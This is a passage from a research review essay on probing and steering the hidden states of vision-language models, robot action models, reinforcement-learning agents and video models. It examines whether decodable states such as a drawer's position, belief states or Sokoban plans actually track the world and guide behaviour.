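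This is a clearer gap than the one in IMAVB, but the probe is also less necessary here, because an overseer could ask the model whether the photograph contains enough information and usually get the right answer. In IMAVB, asking directly worked barely better than guessing. The probe would add more there if its reading came from the film, but the wording explains most of its score.

He and Chen narrowed the gap by training the model to output an explicit decision to answer or abstain before anything else. This raised the 3B model's share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 86.3% on a test set where guessing would score 50%. They had first tried training the model to match its ordinary hidden states to those it produced when judging answerability, which made almost no difference. The model already contained the information, and training helped when it acted directly on the decision.

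### Answers that never needed the picture

A VLM can also describe a picture it was not given. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, asked whether a probe can detect this faked visual understanding when a picture is present. They ran each question with and without its picture. If the model gave the same answer in similar words both times, they labelled the answer a mirage. If its response without the picture was that it needed one, they labelled its answer with the picture as genuine. These labels are only a proxy, because a picture may confirm what the model would have guessed.

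To stop the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers reworded each question several times and looked for pairs of wordings where one produced a mirage and the other did not, given the same picture. Linear probes on the main hidden states identified mirages with 57 to 75% accuracy on individual benchmarks, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 71 to 97% when the probes received the difference between the two hidden states in each pair. But an overseer with only one answer to check has no second hidden state with which to calculate that difference.

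Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from clues in the text. In the other, it forms something like a false image internally and then describes it. If they are right, a probe could read a clear "pneumonia" from the hidden states of a model that had made up the X-ray. They leave testing the distinction with causal interventions to future work.

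A probe can also detect a change in the picture without detecting the fact the question asks about. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the relevant part of 83 pictures and trained probes on the image encoders of six VLMs. The probes could tell blurred pictures from clear ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, while the models' answers changed for only 2 to 11% of the pictures. Zhang chose these 83 pictures because blurring them hardly affected one of the models, which exaggerates the contrast. Detecting that a shirt is blurred, for example, is much easier than representing its colour.

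### If a state does not guide the answer, is it a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use would exclude a state that makes no difference to what a model does. Most states in these experiments make some difference. The worker's distance shifted the hazard score in the right direction, and the third leg shifted the answer slightly. A person can believe that a spider is harmless and still jump back from it, so a state could still count as a belief when a stronger influence overrides it.

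Whether a model uses a state can also depend on the prompt. The state that separates answerable from unanswerable questions has little effect when a VLM is answering a question, but the model's output reflects the distinction when someone asks whether the question can be answered. It seems reasonable to call this a belief that the model fails to act on. The same issue arises with robots, whose outputs are movements.

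Some decodable facts clearly do guide answers. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B drawings of coloured shapes joined by arrows. They found the positions where a probe could decode a fact and replaced the hidden states there with an average hidden state. When the fact was a node's shape, this lowered the model's accuracy by up to 56 points more than doing the same at an equal number of random positions. Results for colour were similar.

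Linear probes could also decode which way an arrow pointed, but the model answered questions about the arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Replacing the hidden states could hardly lower that score, so the intervention cannot show whether the model uses the information. The evidence that the hidden states contain this information is also weaker than it looks, because Yoshida and colleagues counted a probe as successful if it beat guessing at any position, and with many positions some probes will do so by luck.

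The arrow's direction is the hardest of these states to call a belief, because although a probe may be able to recover it, nobody has found a question that the model uses it to answer. If that remains so, it is unclear whether the model believes anything about the arrow or its hidden states only preserve part of the picture.

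## What can be read out of robot models, and does it track the world?

Robot models are a natural place to look for an effect of sensory grounding, because they learn from camera images paired with movements and a simulator can supply exact labels for everything around them. Researchers have decoded many facts from their hidden states, including where the gripper is and whether it holds a bowl. But a probe can also predict such facts correctly by tracking the robot's routine instead of the object.

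### Decoding the scene and its changes

Lu and colleagues trained 66 probes on OpenVLA, some to predict facts about objects, such as on(bowl, plate), and the rest to predict facts about the action, such as whether the arm should move towards the plate. They had expected object facts to appear in earlier layers than action facts, but the probes decoded both kinds well at most layers.

They suspect that the scenes varied too little, which made the probes' task easy and hid any difference. They also kept only successful episodes, five for each of ten tasks. A probe trained only on successes has little chance to learn to tell a gripper that holds the bowl from an empty one that has closed where the bowl usually is.

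The current scene is in OpenVLA's input, so it is no surprise that its hidden states contain some of it. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, therefore tried to predict how the scene was about to change. They averaged the model's input vectors for each moment into a single vector e and calculated

Δe = e(t + K) − e(t)

where t is the current step and K is the number of steps ahead. They then trained probes to predict Δe from the hidden states at step t. Their score was R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The best probes scored between 0.09 and 0.18 one step ahead, and between 0.52 and 0.67 thirty steps ahead. They consistently beat probes that had only the input vectors, and linear probes did at least as well as more complex ones. An early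 version of OpenVLA, with less robot training, showed little of this.

Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has learned an implicit model of the world, which is a strong reading of the evidence. Much of what changes in these pictures is probably the position of the arm, which follows similar paths in every run of a task. A probe could predict that change from how far the arm has moved along its path, even if the model represented nothing about how objects respond to being pushed or lifted. The probe's target is also an average over the whole input, so an overseer can't use it to tell which object will move.

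*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) compared four robot models: OpenVLA, π0.5, and π0.5's relatives π0 and π0-FAST. Linear probes recovered the position of the robot's hand with an R² of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an R² of 0.53 to 0.99. The probes did much worse at predicting the movement the model was about to command, especially on data from real robots.

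These are facts about the robot rather than the objects around it. OpenVLA had to infer the hand's position from a single image, but the other models can also take measurements of the robot's pose as input, so a probe on those models may just be recovering one of these measurements.

### Steering a robot through its hidden states

Buurmeijer and colleagues also tested whether the directions their probes found affect what the robot does. Suppose a probe with weights w predicts that the robot will lift an object 14 cm, and the limit is 10 cm. Their method adds the vector

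u = (limit − reading) × w/‖w‖²

to the hidden state at every position in one layer. This is the smallest change that brings the reading down to the limit. If the reading is already within the limit, the method changes nothing.

They applied it to π0.5, in simulation for the wine bottle task and on a real robot arm for the other tasks. The table shows how often the robot did what the researchers preferred.

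| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified | Changed prompt | Changed hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 74% |
| Take a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Take a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 100% |

This is good evidence that the directions affect the model's behaviour. But the probe in the blender task predicts which object the robot will take, and that is closer to an intention than to a belief about the world, such as where the banana is. Buurmeijer and colleagues also note that the method guarantees only the probe's reading, not the robot's behaviour.

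Some readable directions in robot models seem to come from training that involved no robots. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the feed-forward part of each layer, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors. They interpreted each vector by listing the words it makes most probable. The words in a list shared a recognisable theme about as often in π0 as in PaliGemma, the VLM π0 was built from.

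The themes also affected movement. Häon and colleagues chose groups of vectors related to "fast" and "slow" in OpenVLA and set their weights to a fixed value. The arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones, although no one had trained the model to connect these words with the effects of its movements. So some of a robot model's readability can come from the words it learned earlier and not from learning to act.

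### Moving the drawer without moving the robot

A drawer opens because the robot pulls it, so in ordinary runs the drawer's position correlates with the arm's position and the elapsed time. A readout could therefore predict how far open the drawer is without using any information about the drawer. *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator by varying the drawer and the robot separately.

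A linear readout was trained on hidden states from SmolVLA, a small open robot model, using 24 runs in which a robot opened a drawer. On new runs, its average error was 5.6 mm, for a drawer that opens 160 mm. It was then tested on pictures of the robot held in each of four poses, with the drawer set to six positions from closed to fully open. Its average error on these pictures was 74 mm, compared with 51 mm for a constant estimate of 100 mm.

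To measure how well the readout follows the drawer, Kim and colleagues used the endpoint gain:

gain = (reading when open − reading when closed) / (true position when open − true position when closed)

The robot's pose stays the same in both pictures. A gain of 1 means the reading changes by as much as the drawer moves, 0 means it doesn't change, and a negative gain means it changes in the wrong direction. SmolVLA's gain was 0.18, so when the drawer moved 160 mm, the reading changed by only about 29 mm. Changing the robot's pose while the drawer stayed still shifted the reading by about 16 mm.

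Kim and colleagues ran the same test on OpenVLA and on a faucet that turns through 80 degrees.

| Object and model | Error in ordinary runs | Error when varied separately | Endpoint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, SmolVLA | 4.4° | 38.4° | 0.02 |
| Faucet, OpenVLA | 3.3° | 37.1° | 0.05 |

The gain was below 1 in all 12 test scenes for each combination. More complex readouts did not fix the problem. On a further set of scenes, π0 and GR00T N1.6 had drawer gains of 0.11 and 0.24, and faucet gains close to 0.

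A simplified example shows how an accurate readout can have such a low gain. Suppose the hidden state contains two numbers, the drawer's position d and the distance a the arm has pulled. In ordinary runs the two are equal, so the readout 0.18d + 0.82a is exactly right. If someone opens the drawer by 160 mm without moving the arm, the reading changes by only 0.18 × 160 = 29 mm. The regression method Kim and colleagues used penalises large weights, so it favours whichever signal is more prominent in the hidden states.

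Kim and colleagues found that the time and the robot's pose, without any picture, predicted the drawer's position to within 1.5 mm on average in ordinary runs, which is more accurate than either model's readout. High accuracy in ordinary runs therefore requires no information about the drawer itself, though this doesn't show that the readouts rely on the same cues.

The weakness matters most when the robot fails. In a small experiment with a SmolVLA model trained to open a different drawer, 7 of 20 attempts failed. At the end of each failed attempt, the drawer was fully closed, but the readout put it between 97 and 125 mm open. Someone relying on that readout would have thought the robot had nearly finished.

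### Vision encoders without robot training

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in four vision encoders with no robot policy attached. They froze each encoder and trained a linear readout on its output from the same kind of ordinary runs.

| Encoder | Drawer gain | Faucet gain |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| VC-1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| R3M | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| DINOv3 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

For DINOv3, the average error on the drawer was 3.9 mm in ordinary pictures and 77 mm in the controlled ones. The encoders' drawer gains are similar to or higher than those of the robot models, so low gains are not limited to robot models, and training on robot actions did not obviously raise them. Kim and colleagues warn against ranking the models by these figures, because the models differ in the size of their hidden states and in how they process pictures. Still, the robot models show no clear advantage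 here, as they should if learning to act made an object's position much easier to read.

### Is the model wrong about the drawer, or only the readout?

A low gain depends on both the readout and the hidden states. The model may represent the drawer's position well even though the readout doesn't capture it, and some of Kim and colleagues' other results suggest that this is part of the explanation.

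They trained one readout on 36 pictures from ordinary runs and another on 36 controlled pictures of the same scenes, with the drawer in the same positions. For SmolVLA, training on the controlled pictures cut the error on controlled tests from 52.6 to 26.5 mm. Both readouts used hidden states from the same frozen model, so those states must have contained information about the drawer that the first readout had failed to use. But the error in ordinary runs rose from 37.4 to 53.1 mm, and the readout became more sensitive to the robot's pose.

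Adding the 36 controlled pictures to the full set of ordinary ones worked better. With a non-linear readout, this cut the error on controlled pictures from 78.5 to 39.4 mm and raised the error on ordinary ones only from 3.7 to 5.3 mm. Sensitivity to the robot's pose still tripled. Some other mixtures of the two kinds of data reduced both errors, so the trade-off isn't inevitable, but no mixture improved every measure.

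*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for readouts of how far along a task is. Such a readout can work well in ordinary runs just by tracking a familiar movement, so the paper also tests it after swapping a noun in the instruction, which changes the task. Training on counterfactual cases made progress decodable in this stronger sense too, but with that tradeoff.

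Averaging over the picture also hides information. When Kim and colleagues read only the patches that covered the drawer, the gain rose to about 0.5 for both SmolVLA and OpenVLA. A separate readout that was given only the coordinates of a box around the drawer had a gain of about 1.07, even though it was trained only on ordinary runs. The pictures therefore contain the necessary information, and a readout can learn to use it from ordinary runs if the drawer's location is explicit. But the researchers located the drawer using the simulator's records, which someone watching a real robot would not have.

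The controlled pictures may also be too unlike the scenes in the ordinary runs. An open drawer with the arm far away never appears in those runs, so the model might represent that combination badly even if it tracks drawers well in familiar scenes. Kim and colleagues say their results cannot separate this explanation from two others, that the readout used the wrong features or that the hidden states lack the information.

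A low gain also does not imply that the robot will fail. In a related experiment with a stove, the readout's gain was almost exactly 0, but the robot succeeded in 1,128 of 1,216 runs. The readout was therefore not measuring the information the robot used to operate the stove.

Kim and colleagues did not reproduce the contrast between high accuracy and low gain when they tried to read a mug's position along one axis of the table. The average error was 128 mm in ordinary runs and 40 mm in controlled pictures, where the mug's position varied by 60 mm. The gain was only 0.14, but the readout was already too inaccurate in ordinary runs for anyone to trust. In a follow-up, none of the 64 starting positions met the researchers' requirements for both physical validity and similarity to the training data, so they calculated no gain. The main finding therefore rests on a simulated drawer and faucet,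 each of which can move in only one way.

### Replaying another task

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) recorded the hidden states of the robot model π0.5 while it completed one task. They then gave it the scene and instruction for a second task. At every step, they overwrote two layers of its action expert, the module that produces movements, with the recorded states to see what the robot would do.

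If the recorded states mean something like "pick up the soup", the arm might go to the soup in the new scene. If they specify a path to a place, the arm should go wherever it went before. Grant and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each movement with the movements from both tasks, leaving out near ties. π0.5's movements were closer to those from the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 episodes. When they injected random vectors of the same size instead, this fell to about half the time, as expected by chance.

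| Model | Trials | Followed the recorded task | Completed the second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 96.4% | 5.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The effect was not strong in every model. GR00T N1.5 and SmolVLA followed the recorded task only slightly more often than chance, although the injection still stopped them from completing the second task. In SmolVLA, the rate was 78.6% when the states were injected into the action expert and 25.6% when they were injected into the VLM. Leaving out ties also raises the rates for some models. In X-VLA, 60% of the steps were near ties. When Grant and colleagues counted ties, the rates for the top three models ranged from 52.8% to 99.6%.

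They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real robot arm, using two tasks, putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. When they injected the block-stacking states, the arm stacked blocks in 26 of 26 trials even though its instruction was about the toy. When they injected the toy states while the instruction was to stack blocks, it went for the toy in 18 of 26 trials. Without the injection it never did the wrong task, and injecting random vectors produced the wrong task in 1 of 48 trials.

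Grant and colleagues then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's old position and grasped whatever was there, sometimes another block and sometimes nothing. Without the injection, the arm went to the object's new position.

These results show that the injected states specify a place rather than an object, but they are weaker evidence about whether π0.5 normally keeps track of objects. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, so the model had little chance to correct the movement using the new scene. By those layers, it may already have turned a representation of the object into a path. The unmodified robot found the moved object, which suggests that it uses the camera, at least for shifts of this size on that arm.

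The injections may still help explain why these models are brittle. In Grant and colleagues' opening example, a model trained to put a can of soup in a basket dropped the soup on the floor when they moved the basket 5 cm. If the model has learned a path for each familiar scene, a probe could decode "the basket is on the left" correctly while the arm heads for the basket's usual place.

### Decoding the instruction and following it

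Linear probes can also detect what kind of instruction a robot model received. Grant and colleagues gave the models correct, empty and negated instructions, along with several other kinds. In the late layers of every model that takes language, a probe identified the kind of instruction with more than 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials. The kind of instruction could be decoded from the hidden states but didn't guide the output, as with the VLMs that answered against what they had seen.

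The models do still use instructions. With an empty instruction, π0.5's success rate fell from 92.6% to 5.8% on a set of tasks where the scene doesn't show what to do, and from 91.0% to 31.6% on a set where the scene gives a better clue. On that second set, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%. Grant and colleagues conclude that the models rely on language mainly when the scene leaves the goal open.

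Other experiments suggest that the models learn instructions and scenes as pairs. *LA4VLA* (2026) gave a model opposite instructions, such as to move up or down towards a target. When each instruction came with its matching image, the model moved in clearly different ways. When the researchers replaced or removed the image, the movements were no longer clearly separate. If the model had learned what "up" means for its arm, it should still have moved up.

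*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes changes that leave the right movement the same, such as a reworded instruction, from changes that call for a different movement, such as a new target. Both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 did much worse on the second kind. The paper finds that these models can respond to the wording and track objects visually but still choose the wrong action, often a path memorised for another task. Probes for the instruction and the object could therefore both be right without showing where the arm was about to go.

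*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) examined finer changes in wording in the same two models. It took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and changed the instruction in one of five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a more general word, reversing a direction such as "left", naming an object that wasn't in the scene, or deleting the instruction. It then estimated how much each layer of the action module contributed to the resulting change in the predicted movement.

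Reversing directions had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect. In GR00T N1.7, the effect was about as large as that of using a synonym, even though the absent object made the task impossible. π0.5 was somewhat more sensitive to verbs than to nouns, while GR00T N1.7 was more sensitive to nouns.

Most of these figures are estimates from gradients. To check them, the researchers restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured the effect directly. The correlation between the estimates and the direct measurements was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the two had opposite signs. The detailed results for π0.5 are therefore much less reliable than those for GR00T N1.7.

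In GR00T N1.7, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement but barely changed the overall geometry of the hidden states. A small difference between hidden states can therefore matter a great deal for the robot's movement, and a probing method that looks for the most prominent differences could miss it.

The study fits Grant and colleagues' results, because a model can react to a changed word at each step and still complete the familiar task when the scene makes the goal obvious. But the study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so when "left" became "right", it could show that the movement had changed, not whether the arm would have gone right. To find that out, researchers would need to let the robot act on the changed instruction and watch where it goes.

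## What can be read out of agents and video models trained without language?

Some game-playing and navigation agents learn only by acting, and some video models learn only from footage. They are a better test of what sensing and acting contribute on their own than robot models, which are built on language models. Most of the agents are small and work in games or simulated houses, where researchers can often calculate what an ideal observer would know at each step.

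### The belief state

Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, and an agent has a sensor that names the correct door 80% of the time. Before any reading, each door has a probability of 0.5. If the first reading is "left", Bayes' rule gives

P(left) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The table continues the example. The last column is the natural logarithm of P(left)/P(right).

| Reading | P(left) | P(right) | Log-odds of left |
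|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Left" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "Left" | 0.94 | 0.06 | 2.77 |
| "Right" | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.39 |

In decision theory, this list of probabilities, one for each possible state of the world, is called the belief state. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the general rule for updating it:

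b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, T is the probability that action a turns state s into s′, O is the probability of the new observation o′ in state s′, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The T term matters when the world changes between observations. If the prize switches doors 10% of the time, a probability of 0.8 first drops to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a second "left" then raises it to only 0.92.

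A belief in a proposition, such as "the prize is behind the left door", contains less information than the belief state. The belief state assigns a probability to any proposition about the listed states by adding up the probabilities of the states in which the proposition is true. These probabilities are always coherent. But the belief state assigns no probability to propositions about anything outside the list, such as "the prize is a fake".

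The belief state is also a standard that researchers calculate rather than find in the network, and it can favour the wrong door. After two "left" readings, the prize is behind the right door about 6% of the time. Even in those cases, a good readout of the agent should give 0.94 for the left door. If a probe were trained to name the actual door, that readout would count as an error, although 0.94 is the best estimate from the agent's evidence.

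### Do agents learn it?

The belief state contains everything an agent needs from its past to act as well as possible. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* points out that the belief update has the same form as a recurrent network, which computes each new hidden state from the previous one and the latest observation. A recurrent network could therefore learn something like the belief state just by learning to estimate future rewards.

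Lambrechts and colleagues tested this with recurrent networks that estimate the long-run reward of each action. In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, so the agent has to remember it. The researchers used another network to estimate the mutual information between hidden states and belief states, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other. They did not train a probe. In a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 102 different situations, so the maximum is log₂ 102, or about 6.7 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and networks with more mutual information tended to earn more reward.

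That corridor tests memory rather than uncertainty, because an ideal observer there always knows the exact state. But the pattern also held when the agent sometimes moved at random, and in a task where it had to find a mountain top from noisy altitude readings. The researchers also added variables that did not affect the reward. During training, the hidden states gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the irrelevant ones.

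The experiments included no intervention, so they don't show that the agents used this information. Mutual information also counts any dependence, however complex, so a high value doesn't mean a simple probe could read the belief state.

Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that a linear memory can reproduce the belief state's logits exactly if the state of the world changes in a fully predictable way. In the two-door example with a prize that stays put, each "left" adds 1.39 to the log-odds and each "right" subtracts 1.39, so the agent only needs to keep a running total. A linear probe could read that total perfectly but would fit the probabilities less well, since they level off as they approach 1. The proof doesn't show that agents learn such a memory.

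Language models can track belief states too. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested off-the-shelf language models on sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. Linear probes trained on 1,000 positions and tested on another 4,000 recovered the belief state much better than they recovered shuffled or random versions of it. The researchers also controlled for the possibility that a model tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol. For one process, the belief state and those probabilities are linearly equivalent, so no linear probe could tell them apart. Across all 40, the probes beat the controls by about as much as theory predicted. A readable belief state in an agent is therefore not evidence that acting or sensing made it readable.

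### Maps in the memory of blind agents

*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) describes agents trained to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no camera or touch sensor and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop. They reached the goal 95% of the time in houses they had never been in, mostly by following walls.

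A linear probe on the agent's memory predicted with 98% accuracy whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. A probe using only ten of the memory's 3,072 entries reached 96%. The agent had no collision sensor, but collisions were easy to infer, because a forward move that barely changes the agent's position must have hit something.

The layout of the house is harder to infer. The researchers trained a separate network, the decoder, to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, marking where an agent could walk within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true free space by the total area that either one covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for the memory of an untrained agent moved along the same path. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in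 a corridor, so part of its guess must come from its own knowledge of how houses usually look.

Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's final memory into a second blind agent that started from the same place. They measured efficiency by comparing each path with the shortest one and counting failures as zero. The first agent scored 63% and the second 85%, because the second took shortcuts and skipped the first agent's detours. Agents given an empty memory or an untrained agent's memory scored 13 points lower than those given the inherited memory. The inherited memory helped just as much on the way back from the goal to the start, which suggests it held something like a map rather than a list of moves.

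The transplant shows that the memory contains usable information about the layout. It is weaker evidence that the first agent used that information, because the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories. The first agent did need its memory. With only the latest observation, it almost never reached the goal, and its performance kept improving until it could draw on about 1,000 past steps. But that test removed other information from the memory along with the map.

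The researchers repeated the map decoding on agents with a depth camera and found no convincing evidence of a map. They suggest that richer senses let an agent succeed with simpler strategies. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them. This is some evidence against the hypothesis that sensory grounding makes beliefs easier to read out, since the agents with more sensory input had less readable memories.

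### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned to play Sokoban from rewards alone. In this game, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent receives the whole board as a grid of symbols rather than a picture, so the experiment examines what the agent intends and does not test hidden objects or the benefits of a camera.

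The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The labels, which included "never", came from what happened in the rest of each game. The probes read only the 32 numbers that the agent's memory held for that square, and they did far better than probes on the raw board. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate as it kept computing.

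To test whether the agent used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to the agent's memory for squares on the short route, and the probe's direction for a suitable move to its memory for the start of the long route. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares the success rate with that from adding random directions of similar size.

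| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | With random directions | Agent pushes a box the long way | With random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Some random directions worked much better than others, but the gap is large in most cases. This is strong evidence that the agent uses these representations, because the outcome measured was the agent's behavior over a whole level, not another probe's reading. As in robot models, though, belief and intention are hard to separate. "A box will leave this square to the right" is a prediction about the world, but it comes true only because the agent moves the box.

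### Whether an object has changed

Video models process ordinary scenes instead of grids. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations* (Tjitrahardja, 2026) studied V-JEPA 2, the video model that loses track of hidden balls. The study used 5,000 eight-second clips from cameras that people wore during everyday activities. In half of the clips, an object changed physically, for example in shape or texture. No video supplied clips to both the training and test sets, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a familiar setting, such as a particular kitchen.

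A linear probe on V-JEPA 2's hidden states detected state changes with an AUROC of 0.702, and a probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder reached 0.751. The autoencoder cannot add information about the clip, so any real gain must come from putting existing information in a form that the probe can use more easily. But the two probes were trained with different software and settings, and the second had 16 times as many inputs. Tjitrahardja also used a single split of the data, so it is too early to conclude that the autoencoder made state changes easier to read.

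Tjitrahardja then looked at five clips for each of the ten features that rose most around the moment of change. Five features could be tentatively described, such as a hand shifting its grip on an object, and the other five remained ambiguous. All the clips came from moments when the feature peaked close to a change, when hands are usually busy anyway. The descriptions mostly concern hands rather than the objects' new states. A probe that relied on such features could track the hand instead of the object, like the robot readouts that followed the arm instead of the drawer. Nobody has yet switched these features off to see what depends on them.

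### Surprise at impossible events

Some tests of video models need no trained probe. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tests V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, with a method from research on infants. The researchers showed the model pairs of videos, one of which contained an impossible event, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never reappears. They measured the model's "surprise" as the distance between the hidden states it predicted for the next frames and the actual ones. Surprise was higher for the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, and in 66% and 62% on two others. Untrained copies of the network scored close to 50%.

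Two multimodal language models, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. This may not mean that models trained on video alone are better, because the researchers tested the two kinds of model differently. They used the video models' internal predictions but had to ask the language models which video was impossible, and a model can answer wrongly even when its hidden states are correct. Both language models are also old by now.

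The result for video models has not held up well on harder tests. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes and found that most models performed at chance, while people were almost perfect. Xie and Alanwar later found that one version of V-JEPA 2 scored 53 to 54% on the same test.

A high score doesn't establish that a model represents the hidden object either. Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor for 3,000 steps on rendered scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. The share of scenes in which it predicted that the ball would be in the box rose from at most 17% to 100%, and its score on IntPhys rose from 84.2% to 93.3%. But similar training that never required the predictor to fill in the inside of a box raised the score to 94.3%, and that version still mostly failed to predict the ball.

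The new expectation also persisted despite contrary evidence. In another test, the ball disappeared behind a masked strip, and the end of the clip showed the strip empty. The predictor trained on boxes still favoured the ball in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds behind the mask. For a predictor trained on ordinary video, with part of each clip hidden from some moment to the end, that share fell to 5% within 0.8 seconds. An ideal observer would also take the empty strip into account, so the box training seems to have produced a habit of expecting balls more than a belief that responds to evidence.

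Generated videos show a related weakness. *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026) examined 9,600 videos from 23 models, some of which take text prompts. When the camera looked away from an event and then back, the models tended to resume the event from where the camera had left it, instead of showing what should have happened meanwhile. They kept the old belief state but did not apply the T term, which moves it forward.

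### Steering the model or only the probe

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) looks for representations of physical facts inside V-JEPA 2 and another video model, VideoMAEv2. About a third of the way through V-JEPA 2's layers, the accuracy of linear probes for whether a video was physically possible rose from near chance to between 85 and 95%. Probes could read an object's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction of movement only from about a third of the way through. Probe accuracy did not jump in this way on tasks that depend less on the order of events, such as counting objects.

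The researchers then suppressed attention between nearby moments in those layers. Accuracy at telling possible from impossible videos dropped from 78.3% to 51.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in still pictures fell only from 33.7% to 30.3%. This identifies part of the computation that produces the signal, though the result is still measured with a probe.

The direction of movement was easy to read but hard to change. The model spreads it over 40 to 50 independent directions in its hidden states. Adjusting only one of these left the decoded movement more than 80 degrees off target, and the researchers had to adjust all of them together to bring the error below half a degree. Joseph and colleagues conclude that these models have no compact set of physical variables like those in a physics engine. So training on video doesn't guarantee that a model will be organized in a way that is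 easy to edit or search.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports much simpler control over VideoMAE. A probe at layer 5 could tell possible from impossible videos with 70% accuracy. Adding a multiple of the probe's own weights to the hidden states pushed its estimate that a video was impossible to 1, and subtracting it pushed the estimate to 0. But this has to happen. If the added vector is αw/‖w‖, the total inside the probe's sigmoid becomes

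w·h + b + α‖w‖

which rises with α whatever the model does with the information. Alam also found that changes after layer 5 had no effect and took this as a sign that the model represents physics in the earlier layers. Later changes could not have affected a probe that reads layer 5. A real test would check whether the model fills in missing parts of a video differently, just as Bush and colleagues checked where the agent went.

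### Choosing what to look for

Agents like these may represent what they can't observe more cleanly than a robot model does, because their tasks force them to keep track of it. But like robot models, they don't produce language, so people have to guess what to probe for. Bush and colleagues correctly worked out from Sokoban's rules that a planner would need to represent movements square by square, but few settings are simple enough for this. Sparse autoencoders reduce the guessing, but Tjitrahardja could describe only half of the top ten features, and those only tentatively.

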